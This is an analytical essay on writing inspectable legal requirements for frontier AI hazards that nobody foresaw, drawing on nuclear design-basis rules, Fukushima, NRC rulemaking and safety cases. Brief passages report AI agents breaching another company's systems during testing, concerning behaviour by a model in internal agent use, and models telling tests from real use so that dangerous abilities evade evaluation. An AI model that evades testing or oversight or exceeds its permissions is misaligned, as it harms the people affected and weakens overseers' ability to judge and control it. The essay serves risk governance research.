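# Inspectable Requirements for Frontier AI Hazards That No Standard Anticipates

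## Design basis, voluntary commitments and inspectable requirements

Regulators of dangerous industries usually name the accidents that a plant or machine must survive. The operator shows by calculation and test that it would survive them, and an inspector checks the work. This method suits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them) poorly, because the companies that train these models, called frontier developers, keep discovering what a model can do after they have made it. In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into another company's systems, and the event fell outside California's law on frontier AI. Regulators who want to do better will find it hard to write a duty that covers hazards nobody has described and is still definite enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has met it.

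### The design basis of a reactor

The vocabulary for this problem comes from nuclear power. When the US Atomic Energy Commission began to oversee civilian reactors in the 1950s, it had no record of reactor accidents, so its staff imagined the worst accident they thought realistic and asked designers to prove that it would not harm the public. They assumed that the largest pipe in the cooling system broke in two, the power was cut, and whichever pump or generator was most needed at that moment failed.

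Engineers call such an event a design-basis accident. The *Design-basis accident* entry in the glossary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors, defines it as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the systems, structures and components on which public health and safety depend. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* gives other examples, such as the ejection of a control rod from the core or the sudden seizure of the largest coolant pump. It also gives numerical limits. For example, no transient (a lesser upset than an accident) should push the pressure in the reactor vessel above 110% of its design value. The Department of Energy's *Design Basis* adds the functions that each component must perform and the values that bound its design. An inspector can therefore check the plant against specific events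 and figures.

Whatever lies outside that set is beyond design basis. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* entry uses the phrase for accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. That definition covers only events that someone thought of and dismissed. The wider sense, which matters more for AI, also includes events that engineers underestimated, such as the tsunami that came over the seawall at Fukushima in 2011, and events that nobody thought of.

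### Why a frontier model has no agreed equivalent

A reactor's designers choose its functions, whereas a frontier developer trains a model on a very large body of data and then tests it to find out what it can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called this the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, because dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and decided not to release publicly, is an example. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to hack, and its hacking skills came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

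A model's ability also changes after training ends. Developers now connect models to other software, known as scaffolding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that ability and risk depend increasingly on this scaffolding and on the computing power used to run the system. The same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to work through them.

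Testing depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do, and elicitation often falls short. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The legal scholar Noam Kolt also points out that abilities are observed only when somebody tests for them.

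Drawing up the list is also hard because standard engineering methods for identifying hazards may not suit frontier AI. In a hazard and operability study, analysts go through a process parameter by parameter and apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to identify deviations such as no flow, more pressure or less cooling. This assumes that the system has known parameters and an intended way of working. Ziosi and colleagues argue that frontier AI's generality and non-linear internal interactions strain methods designed for bounded systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on AI safety cases, acknowledges that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies the economists Kay and King's term "radical uncertainty", a condition in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. That is probably too pessimistic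 for hazards such as cyberattack, which researchers have warned about for years, but it fits the other hazards.

A design basis also needs a pass mark. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to hold a model to a figure like that, so lawmakers and companies use two substitutes.

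A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, set it at 10^26 operations. Computation is easy to measure and forecast early, but it is a poor measure of danger, and Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the standard counterexample, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which stated safeguards are required. It is closer to a design basis than a compute threshold is, and Koessler and colleagues prefer it as the trigger for safeguards. But it can work only for an ability that someone has listed and managed to elicit.

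### Four ways to fall outside the list

A developer's safety framework, the document explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, may omit an entire kind of hazard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a zero for its treatment of unknown risks because the company described no procedure, internal or external, for finding new risk domains before release. The company also gave no reason for leaving out persuasion. Persuasion is an imperfect example because other people had already identified it as a hazard, but nobody can cite a hazard that no one has thought of. A regulator can address such omissions by requiring developers to search for new hazards.

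In other cases the hazard is listed but its severity is underestimated, and cyberattack is the clearest example. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023. In about 2024, the best models available could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In 2026, the institute's testers gave Mythos Preview access to vulnerable networks and directed it to attack them, and it carried out attacks in several stages. The model also scored 100% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the benchmark can no longer be used to tell stronger models apart. A safety margin helps in such cases. It includes safeguards that take effect well before models reach the level of ability that causes concern, and tests hard enough that the best models don't get the maximum score.

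A rule that takes effect at public release misses hazards that arise during internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company. It also misses hazards that arise during testing, which can do harm too, as the July 2026 breach shows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. Most of the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, which a rule about released models would not have covered.

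Finally, known parts may combine in an unexpected way. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a language model internet access, the ability to run code, hardware documentation and remote control of an automated laboratory. The resulting agent sometimes outlined and carried out viable methods of making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Tests of the model alone would have missed much of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that control can weaken even if an AI becomes no more capable, because developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components of the real deployment. The remedy is to test the assembled system and retest it when someone adds a part.

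### Requirements and voluntary commitments

Companies make voluntary commitments without a law requiring them to, and can change or drop them without legal penalty. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, for example, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

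A requirement is a legal duty whose breach a public authority can penalise. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a US National Academies study of high-hazard industries, likewise describes a regulation as "a binding command, not a voluntary guideline". Mature industries use both binding rules and voluntary guidelines. American nuclear plants, for instance, have kept their guidelines for the most severe accidents voluntary alongside a binding 2019 rule.

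A company can breach a legally binding requirement for years if nobody is able to check. A requirement is inspectable when compliance leaves evidence that someone other than the regulated company has the right to examine and the ability to judge. An agency with a right of entry but no technical staff can examine the evidence but cannot judge it.

### Four forms of rule

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they address one contributor to an accident or the whole problem. The four resulting types differ considerably in what they can require for a hazard that no one foresaw.

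Prescriptive rules require a particular measure, such as fitting a certain valve or inspecting a pipe at fixed intervals, so compliance is easy to check. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI example, a rule that developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Such a rule can help against an unforeseen hazard only if the prescribed measure happens to be useful.

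Performance-based rules require a result for one part of the problem and leave the method open. Most of them need a measurable hazard, such as sulphur dioxide from a chimney, but some apply whatever the cause. A rule that everyone must be able to leave a building within a stated time covers a fire as well as a gas leak that the architect never considered. An AI counterpart might require a developer to show that it can cut off a running model's access to outside systems within a set number of minutes, whatever the reason.

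Management-based rules require a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan, carry it out, keep records and revise the plan. The National Academies' rationale is that catastrophic risks can arise from interactions that are hard to anticipate and specific to one site, and that the regulator will not know of them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the same case for AI and argue that such rules may be the only practical option where harms are ill-defined or hidden. They cite the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not reliably classify her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night.

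Coglianese and Crum also cite evidence from other fields, where planning duties have been associated with less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. Those harms are frequent enough for officials to count, but the National Academies are more cautious about rare disasters. They say that a fall in risk may be impossible to prove, and that the rules work only if the regulator can audit them and the companies can do the analysis.

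A general duty directly requires an outcome. The best-known American version, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, requires workplaces free from "recognized hazards", so it does not cover the unanticipated hazards at issue here. Liability for harm, such as the penalties for oil spills, can cover more hazards because it need not depend on a list of them. But it takes effect only after the damage, companies may underestimate their exposure, and bankruptcy limits what they can pay. The National Academies doubt that liability is enough on its own where the harm could be catastrophic.

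### Five questions for any regime

Real regimes mix these forms, so a label such as "management-based" is not very informative about any one of them. Asking the same five plainer questions about a reactor rule, an AI statute and a lawsuit makes them comparable.

1. **What triggers the duty?** It may be a listed accident, a threshold, a release or an incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger tied to the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, which would not depend on anyone predicting which model is dangerous.
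2. **What must the company do?** Searching for new hazards is a different task from guarding against known ones.
3. **What evidence is left?** Test records, logs and dated decisions let an outsider reconstruct what the company knew and when.
4. **Who may examine it?** The scope of the examination counts as much as the examiner. A compliance review checks that a developer does what its framework says; an adequacy review checks that what the framework says is good enough. A company with a thin framework can pass the former every year.
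5. **What follows from failure?** The answer may be a fine, an order to stop, a lawsuit or nothing at all.

### Is it fair to demand preparation for the unknown?

A company can reasonably object that the law should tell it what to do, and that "prepare for the unknown" does not. Schuett and colleagues grant much of this, because specific rules give developers more certainty, are easier and cheaper to enforce, and leave less room for dispute than broad principles. They still favour starting with principles, under close oversight, and adding more detailed rules later, partly because they assume frontier developers can handle the uncertainty. That assumption is easier to accept for a few very rich companies than for small ones.

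The usual answer to the objection is that the duty requires a company to look for new hazards, allow for error in its own estimates, and be able to stop a system and repeat the risk assessment when new facts come in. A company can do all of this without being able to foresee the specific hazard, and prosecutors have framed charges in similar terms. After the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, they accused the company of breaching a broad duty of care by failing to identify hazards adequately, assess the risk and put controls in place. But gas plants have accepted methods of hazard identification, and a court can judge an operator against them. Prosecutors of an AI developer would first have to argue over what counts as an adequate search, so the objection keeps some of its force until a regulator or standards body settles that question.

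## Nuclear power: voluntary accident guidelines and the 2019 rule

American nuclear plants have two sets of plans for accidents beyond the design basis. The industry adopted severe accident management guidelines voluntarily in the 1990s. In 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to add mitigation strategies, which rely on portable pumps and generators, and in 2019 it turned that order into a permanent rule. Inspectors have examined both, so a voluntary commitment can be compared with a requirement for much the same class of event.

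### What went wrong at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered their cooling. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose design basis was 5.7 metres (Liu, 2025, *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*). The water flooded the generators and the power distribution system. Reactors keep producing heat after they shut down, so without cooling the three cores overheated and melted. Reactors 5 and 6 stood on higher ground, where emergency diesel power survived, and their cores stayed cool.

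According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'*, an NRC task force concluded that the plant's engineers chose too optimistic a design-basis tsunami and did not fully consider the historical record. People still disagree about whether the operator should have anticipated the tsunami. Tokyo courts acquitted former executives of negligence, accepting that they could not have foreseen a wave of that size, but NRC commissioner Stephen Burns blamed the operator and its regulator for failing to act on new scientific knowledge about flooding.

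Other parts of the accident were harder to foresee. Reactor 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that can run as long as it has water and its valves are open. The condenser stopped working when both mains and battery power failed, apparently because valves inside the containment had closed. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) attributes this to subtle fail-safe logic in the electrical system and warns that other plants may have similar interactions. Operators had to improvise, for example by using car batteries.

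### What inspectors found in the voluntary guidelines

Severe accident management guidelines are instructions for staff whose reactor core is already damaged. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, traces them to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Until then, operators had to work out the cause of an accident before they could choose a procedure, and the procedure was little help if the equipment it relied on was broken. Under the newer instructions, operators repeatedly check key readings and respond to those. In principle, the guidelines were therefore well suited to accidents that nobody had described.

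The industry began a joint programme in 1990. The NRC accepted its approach in 1994 and was satisfied with the progress it reviewed in 1997 and 1998, but it did not make the guidelines part of its routine inspections. Lochbaum, who taught reactor technology at the NRC in 2009 and 2010, began the class on the guidelines by telling trainee inspectors that they could not inspect the guidelines or assess their effectiveness.

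After Fukushima, the NRC had its resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, examine the guidelines even though they were voluntary. In June 2011 it published the results for all 104 operating reactors, located at 65 plants (Claims Journal, 2011).

| What inspectors looked for | Share of plants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines kept in the technical support centre, the command post for accidents | 97% | NRC |
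| Staff received initial training | 92% | NRC |
| Guidelines kept in the control room | 89% | NRC |
| Staff retrained periodically | 77% | Lochbaum |
| Guidelines updated when the plant changed | 75% | Lochbaum |
| Guidelines included in periodic emergency drills | 61% | NRC |
| Guidelines included in periodic reviews of procedures | 42% | NRC |

Every plant had the guidelines, but far fewer kept them current or practised using them. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, NRC inspectors found that the guidelines followed an industry version from July 1997, although a newer one had been available since March 2001. The NRC recorded that Braidwood in Illinois kept its emergency facility's copy in a binder marked "Information Only". The problem was worse at Watts Bar in Tennessee, where the guidelines had operators switch on recombiners, devices that remove explosive hydrogen. Lochbaum reports that the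 owner had stopped testing and maintaining the recombiners and planned to remove them.

The NRC's *Summary of Observations* concluded that no single lapse was a significant safety issue but that implementation was inconsistent. The task force added that the results did not show that the guidelines would have failed in an accident. That is true, but the inspectors had mainly asked where the documents were, how plants updated them and who had trained on them, so the results could not have shown that the guidelines would work, either.

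That spring, inspectors also checked the strategies for large fires and explosions that the NRC had required since 2002. The NRC reported issues with some details at nine of 65 sites. This looks much better than the record of the guidelines, but inspectors checked different things in the two inspections, so the comparison is only suggestive. The NRC also had a clearer remedy for the required strategies, because it could follow up every issue through its normal oversight process and penalise a plant that broke the requirement.

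### The 2012 order and its assumed damage

On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed alternating-current power. The order also covered the loss of normal access to the ultimate heat sink, the river, lake or sea into which a plant discharges its heat. Under the NRC's guidance, a plant has to assume that all its reactors lose both at the same time.

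The response has three phases. Operators first use installed equipment, such as pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the site. Finally, they bring in enough equipment and supplies from elsewhere to continue indefinitely. The industry named its version of the plan FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies".

The order doesn't specify an accident. When the NRC drafted a permanent rule, several commenters asked it to name particular hazards, including solar storms, cyberattacks on the electric grid and explosions in nearby gas lines. The NRC declined. In *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the notice that accompanied the final rule, it explained that events beyond the design basis have no clear limit, so it had plants assume a severe state of damage and prepare for that.

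For example, a solar storm could damage the grid and cut off a plant's outside power for a long time. Under a list-based rule, an inspector could check only whether the list included the storm and whether the owner had analysed it. The order requires that the owner already be able to cool the reactor without outside power, so the cause of the outage matters much less. The NRC acknowledged that the rule did not settle every question about solar storms, but expected the mitigation strategies to help.

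### How the duty became inspectable

The order became section 50.155 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*. The section requires plants to maintain or restore core cooling, containment, and spent fuel pool cooling, with equipment that has enough capacity to do so. Owners must train the people who would use the equipment, be able to read the water level in the fuel pool remotely, and keep records of changes to their arrangements. They must also have strategies for responding to the loss of large areas of the plant to fire or explosion.

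This rule is largely performance-based, and an inspector can check it because engineers can calculate how fast a particular reactor would heat up without cooling. That determines how long workers have to, for instance, connect a pump. The plants timed their staff in control-room simulators and walked through the tasks in the field to show that they could finish in time. An inspector can compare the calculation with the timing without knowing what would cause the accident.

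Inspectors found faults at some plants, and the NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Summary of Findings* lists the results by site. At Perry in Ohio, the owner had no programme for replacing high-temperature hoses and no periodic maintenance for communication equipment. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the connection for the portable generator might not have been reliable after high winds, and some procedures were inadequate. Several other plants, including Palisades and Quad Cities, had no findings. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, according to the NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Cross Regional Panel Meeting Summary*, the fuel for the portable diesel equipment could have caused trouble in extreme cold. The findings at Perry and Arkansas were "green", the lowest of the NRC's four grades of significance, but they concerned specific equipment and procedures, and the owners were held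 responsible for them.

The rule lets plant owners change their arrangements without prior approval if they first demonstrate that the plant will still comply and document the change. Some commenters wanted to require NRC approval for any change that reduced effectiveness. The agency replied that it would be hard to judge whether a change did so. A larger pump, for example, delivers more water but burns fuel faster, so it runs for less time between refuellings. The NRC chose to rely on inspection and enforcement after changes are made.

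Flexibility also makes inspection harder. One commenter wanted the rule to keep the order's three phases because they made clear what plants had to do and what inspectors should verify. The NRC instead kept the phases in its guidance as one acceptable method, so that future designers could propose others. This was reasonable for new reactors that may not need portable equipment, but the commenter was right that a vaguer duty leaves more room for argument.

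The assumed damage can also be too mild. The rule requires plants to assume the loss of all alternating-current power, but the NRC's guidance lets them base their main plan on working batteries, which supply direct current. They need only contingency measures for losing the batteries, such as sending staff to run steam-driven pumps by hand and read instruments with portable meters. At Fukushima the batteries failed too. The National Research Council warned that with neither kind of power, operators would have a few hours at most to restore critical functions. Dissenting NRC staff wrote that the current fleet could not withstand losing both and that sending people to run the pumps by hand would not succeed. A regulator that assumes a state of damage does not have to list causes, but it still has to decide how much damage to assume.

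### The backfit test

The NRC's backfit rule, section 50.109, limits the safety requirements it can add to plants that already have a licence. A new requirement must pass one of several tests, two of which matter here. It passes the first if it is necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety, whatever it costs. Under the second, the NRC must show that the requirement would substantially increase protection and that this gain justifies the cost.

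The cost comparison is essentially a multiplication. Suppose a site has one reactor with 20 years left to run, and analysts expect a particular accident there once in 100,000 years, the highest frequency for beyond-design-basis accidents in the classification Liu describes. Suppose also that the accident would do $10 billion of harm and that a proposed measure would halve its frequency. These figures are illustrative.

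cut in yearly frequency × consequence × remaining years
= 0.000005 × $10 billion × 20
= $1 million

The NRC estimated that an earlier version of its post-Fukushima rule would cost about $1.7 million per site, and a measure at that price would fail the test. Discounting future benefits at 7% a year, one of the rates the NRC uses, would lower the benefit to about $530,000. If the accident were ten times rarer, the undiscounted benefit would be $100,000. Even a very cheap measure could fail, because the NRC must also find that it would substantially improve safety.

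The answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. If the harm were $100 billion, the benefit would be $10 million and the measure would pass easily. If engineers had underestimated the frequency by a factor of 100, as they might with a poorly understood flood, the benefit would rise from $1 million to $100 million. An accident that nobody has imagined has no estimated frequency, so the calculation assigns no benefit to measures against it.

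The NRC's proposed rule required plants to assess radiation releases from several reactors and fuel pools at once, as happened at Fukushima. An industry commenter objected that the NRC had not justified the requirement. The agency agreed, reasoning that such accidents were rare and made up a very small part of a plant's total risk, so a measure against them could not bring a substantial gain. The 2012 order had also made these accidents less likely, so further measures would add less. The plants had already installed the monitoring and promised to keep it, so the NRC left it voluntary.

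The 2012 order did not have to pass this comparison because the NRC judged it necessary for adequate protection, given the uncertainty about extreme natural events. That exception is easier to use soon after a disaster. The industry commenter said that the NRC's 1988 explanation of the backfit rule treats existing requirements as adequate unless significant new information or a gap in the rules shows otherwise. By the time the NRC finished its permanent rule, it counted the order as part of the existing adequate protection.

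### The guidelines leave the draft rule in 2015

In April 2015 the NRC's staff proposed making the severe accident guidelines mandatory. They argued that Fukushima had shown how uncertain external hazards are and that the voluntary approach had not been entirely successful. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015), Burns, who was then chairman, and Commissioners Kristine Svinicki and William Ostendorff all opposed this part of the proposal, and in August the Commission had it removed.

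Burns accepted that some plants had neglected the guidelines, but he believed they had since fixed this. The industry had updated the guidelines and offered to commit on the NRC's public record to maintaining them. In his view, a legal requirement would therefore add little. He cited the NRC's independent advisory committee, which thought accidents that would call for the guidelines were extremely unlikely and didn't want a requirement to distract plants from more important safety work. But he asked the staff to begin checking the guidelines periodically.

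Svinicki objected to the staff's method. The available risk estimates showed only a small safety benefit, so the staff had relied on defence in depth, the principle that several independent layers of protection should stand between a fault and the public. They had not quantified the benefit of these layers. Svinicki quoted earlier Commission warnings that relying on such factors alone could amount to "a thumb on the scale", and argued that the same reasoning could justify any safety requirement.

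She identified a real problem, because a benefit with no number and no limit can outweigh any cost. But requiring numbers excludes hazards that have none, and the backfit rule offers little middle ground except a finding about adequate protection. Burns's reassurance is less convincing, because the NRC was also satisfied with the voluntary programme in 1998, and 13 years later its inspectors found that fewer than half of the plants included the guidelines in their periodic reviews.

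Edwin Lyman, a physicist quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*, criticized the NRC for "allowing the industry to regulate itself". The outcome was a little better than that, because plant owners committed in letters to the NRC to maintain the guidelines and expected inspectors to check them periodically. But the letters also stated, as Lochbaum points out, that the NRC would not review or approve the strategies themselves. The owners therefore accepted a review of their compliance but not of the strategies' adequacy.

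Lochbaum also argued that without a duty to train staff or hold exercises, inspectors would have no performance to judge. This is overstated for document upkeep, because the industry had offered to keep the guidelines current and consistent with other procedures, and inspectors can check that. The criticism is fairer for training and drills, which were not among the commitments that Burns listed.

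### The 2019 vote

In December 2016, the NRC staff sent the Commission the *Draft Final Rule—Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*. Annie Caputo and David Wright joined the Commission before the vote. On 24 January 2019 they and Svinicki, by then chairman, approved a much shorter version. Burns and Jeff Baran dissented. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*, the vote followed party lines, with the Republicans in the majority.

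The majority's most important deletion was the draft's requirement that plants account for their updated earthquake and flood risks in their mitigation strategies. The NRC had required plants to recalculate those risks with current methods after Fukushima. The majority also removed requirements for drills, staffing and communications, a defined chain of command, formal qualification of staff, and integration with the plant's existing emergency procedures. The estimated cost fell from $1.7 million per site to $110,000, as Power Magazine reported in *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

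In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2019), the memorandum recording the decision, the majority reasoned that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection and that no new information had changed that. They also reasoned that most of the deleted items were already in the NRC's guidance, so turning them into law would not make plants substantially safer. For earthquakes and floods, the agency could still examine plants one at a time and modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), saw the vote as one of several recent decisions in which the Commission insisted on stricter backfit analysis.

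Baran explained his dissent in a letter to senators, which the NRC released in May 2019, and called the decision "a complete U-turn". He wrote that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found standards based on the new hazard estimates necessary for adequate protection, and that no commenter had disputed the need to protect the equipment from those hazards. He said plant-by-plant reviews had always been meant to accompany the rule, not replace it. He also warned that climate change would alter flood risks, and that most of the existing estimates were decades old.

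The new estimates were often much worse than the old ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted by Power Magazine, said that roughly two-thirds of American plants faced flood hazards greater than they were originally designed for. At Palisades in Michigan, the recalculated flood from intense local rain was more than 25 feet higher than the original estimate. The industry's trade association replied that plants had already added more than $4 billion of equipment for events beyond the design basis.

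The dissenters have the better argument about hazards. Section 50.155 requires owners to protect the portable equipment only against natural events as large as those in the original design basis, but the equipment is meant for cases where the design basis is wrong. At Fukushima, the wave that destroyed the main pumps could also have destroyed backup pumps protected only against a 5.7-metre tsunami. Plants may protect their equipment better, and the NRC may order them to, but the rule doesn't require it.

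The case for restoring drills is weaker. The NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* confirms that drills remain in the guidance, which sets an interval of eight years. Training is compulsory, and a plant that follows the guidance uses the drills to help meet that legal duty, so the drills are not voluntary in the way the accident guidelines are. However, a plant may propose another method. Eight years is also a long interval, and one commenter wanted exercises at least every three years because skills decline between tests.

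In July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still showed only the 2019 version of the rule, but that may change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026. By June 2026 *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the part of the Code that contains both section 50.155 and the backfit rule, carried a notice of coming amendments that did not list the sections affected.

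### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Researchers disagree about how much nuclear regulation can teach AI regulators. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, and developing quickly in an uncertain direction. They add that people disagree much more about its risks and that private companies play a larger part in its development. Several of these objections target comparisons with nuclear weapons and have less force against comparisons with power plant regulation, one of the four areas Hatz covers.

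Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts for describing a problem, gives examples of policies that failed or would not transfer, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The accident guidelines are a good cautionary example because their lesson depends on how companies behave when nobody checks their work and hardly at all on reactor physics.

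The successful parts of section 50.155 are harder to copy for AI. The deadlines that make it inspectable come from the heat a reactor produces after shutdown, which engineers could already calculate in the 1970s. Nobody can calculate in the same way how long a developer would have between losing control of an AI agent and serious harm. Reactors also change more slowly than frontier models. The Fukushima reactors dated from the 1970s, and an eight-year interval between drills is at least conceivable for a plant that will have changed little by the next one, but a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in a year.

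Another difficulty is that frontier AI has no short list of safety functions to maintain. For a reactor, cooling the core, cooling the spent fuel and preserving the containment cover most of the ways an accident can harm the public. Stopping a running AI model, however, would do nothing about information it had already given to a user.

A regulator that set a deadline for cutting off AI agents could still require companies to assume damage. The company would have to meet the deadline even if an agent had obtained valid passwords and the usual monitoring was down. If the cut-off depended on a system that the agent could also reach, the company would be making the same mistake as a nuclear plant that assumes its batteries will survive.

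## Safety cases: requiring the operator to argue that a system is safe

The NRC lets plant owners choose their equipment, but it decides how much damage they must assume. A regulator that requires a safety case leaves both decisions to the operator. The operator of the plant, platform or aircraft has to look for the hazards, argue that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and defend that argument to someone who can reject it.

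British defence rules define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares it to a case in court, except that the system is presumed unsafe until its operator shows otherwise. A complete case covers what the system is and where people will use it, what could go wrong, how bad that would be, what the operator has done about it, and what will happen if it goes wrong anyway.

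Britain made safety cases part of nuclear licensing in 1965. They spread to other industries partly because rules written after each accident could not keep up with new technology.

### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for an imaginary model. The developer trained the model with 10^26 operations, and anyone with a free online account can use it. A second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts a member of staff. These facts are part of the case's scope, the conditions under which its argument holds.

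The top claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody could establish this by watching the model. By a statistical rule of thumb, n years without such an event show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below about 3/n, so confirming the claim this way would take about 30 million years without one. The developer instead argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The table gives the steps of that argument and a doubt about each.

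| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only certain abilities could lead to 1,000 deaths | Every route to such an event needs one of the listed abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen | Report on the search for risks, with outside verification | The search missed a route |
| The model falls short of the red line for each ability | Below the line, a model adds too little to matter | Expert advice on where the lines belong; test results; outside testers' report | Testers failed to elicit the full ability, or the experts set a line too high |
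| The model will stay below the lines until the next review | Likely improvements fit within a safety buffer | Forecast from past trends | A new tool or prompting method brings a bigger jump |

Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters, because any of them can defeat the claim if true. Suppose a reviewer suspects the testers gave up too early on hacking tasks. The developer can ask an outside team to try for another month. If that team gets no further, the doubt shrinks. If it succeeds, the second claim is false, and the developer must either hold the model back or add safeguards and argue that they are enough.

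The buffer in the sketch covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and further training that uses more than 10% of the original computation. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

People often neglect the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites an AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, so the reader gets a test score but no explanation of why that score means the system is safe.

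### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, started fires that destroyed the platform, and 167 people died in the disaster. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed failures of communication and weak management control. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the energy secretary John Wakeham told MPs that government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions. One prosecution followed an earlier accident in which Occidental's permit-to-work system, the paperwork that controls which jobs crews may do, had broken down. Wakeham said that failings in the same system had probably contributed to the disaster.

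Cullen found that understaffing and poor guidance had weakened the inspections. He also questioned whether that type of inspection "could be an effective means of assessing" how operators managed safety (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). An inspector who checks equipment against rules will find the faults that the rules describe, but the rules did not require Occidental to show how it would find others.

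*Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, that regulations should require a safety case from the operator for each installation. The case had to cover how the company managed safety, how it controlled major hazards, and how people would shelter and escape. Shelter and escape, like a time limit for leaving a building, protect people whatever causes the emergency.

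The government gave responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. Under regulations made in 1992, no one could operate an installation in British waters after 30 November 1995 unless HSE had accepted its safety case. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* shows that the later regulations kept this requirement.

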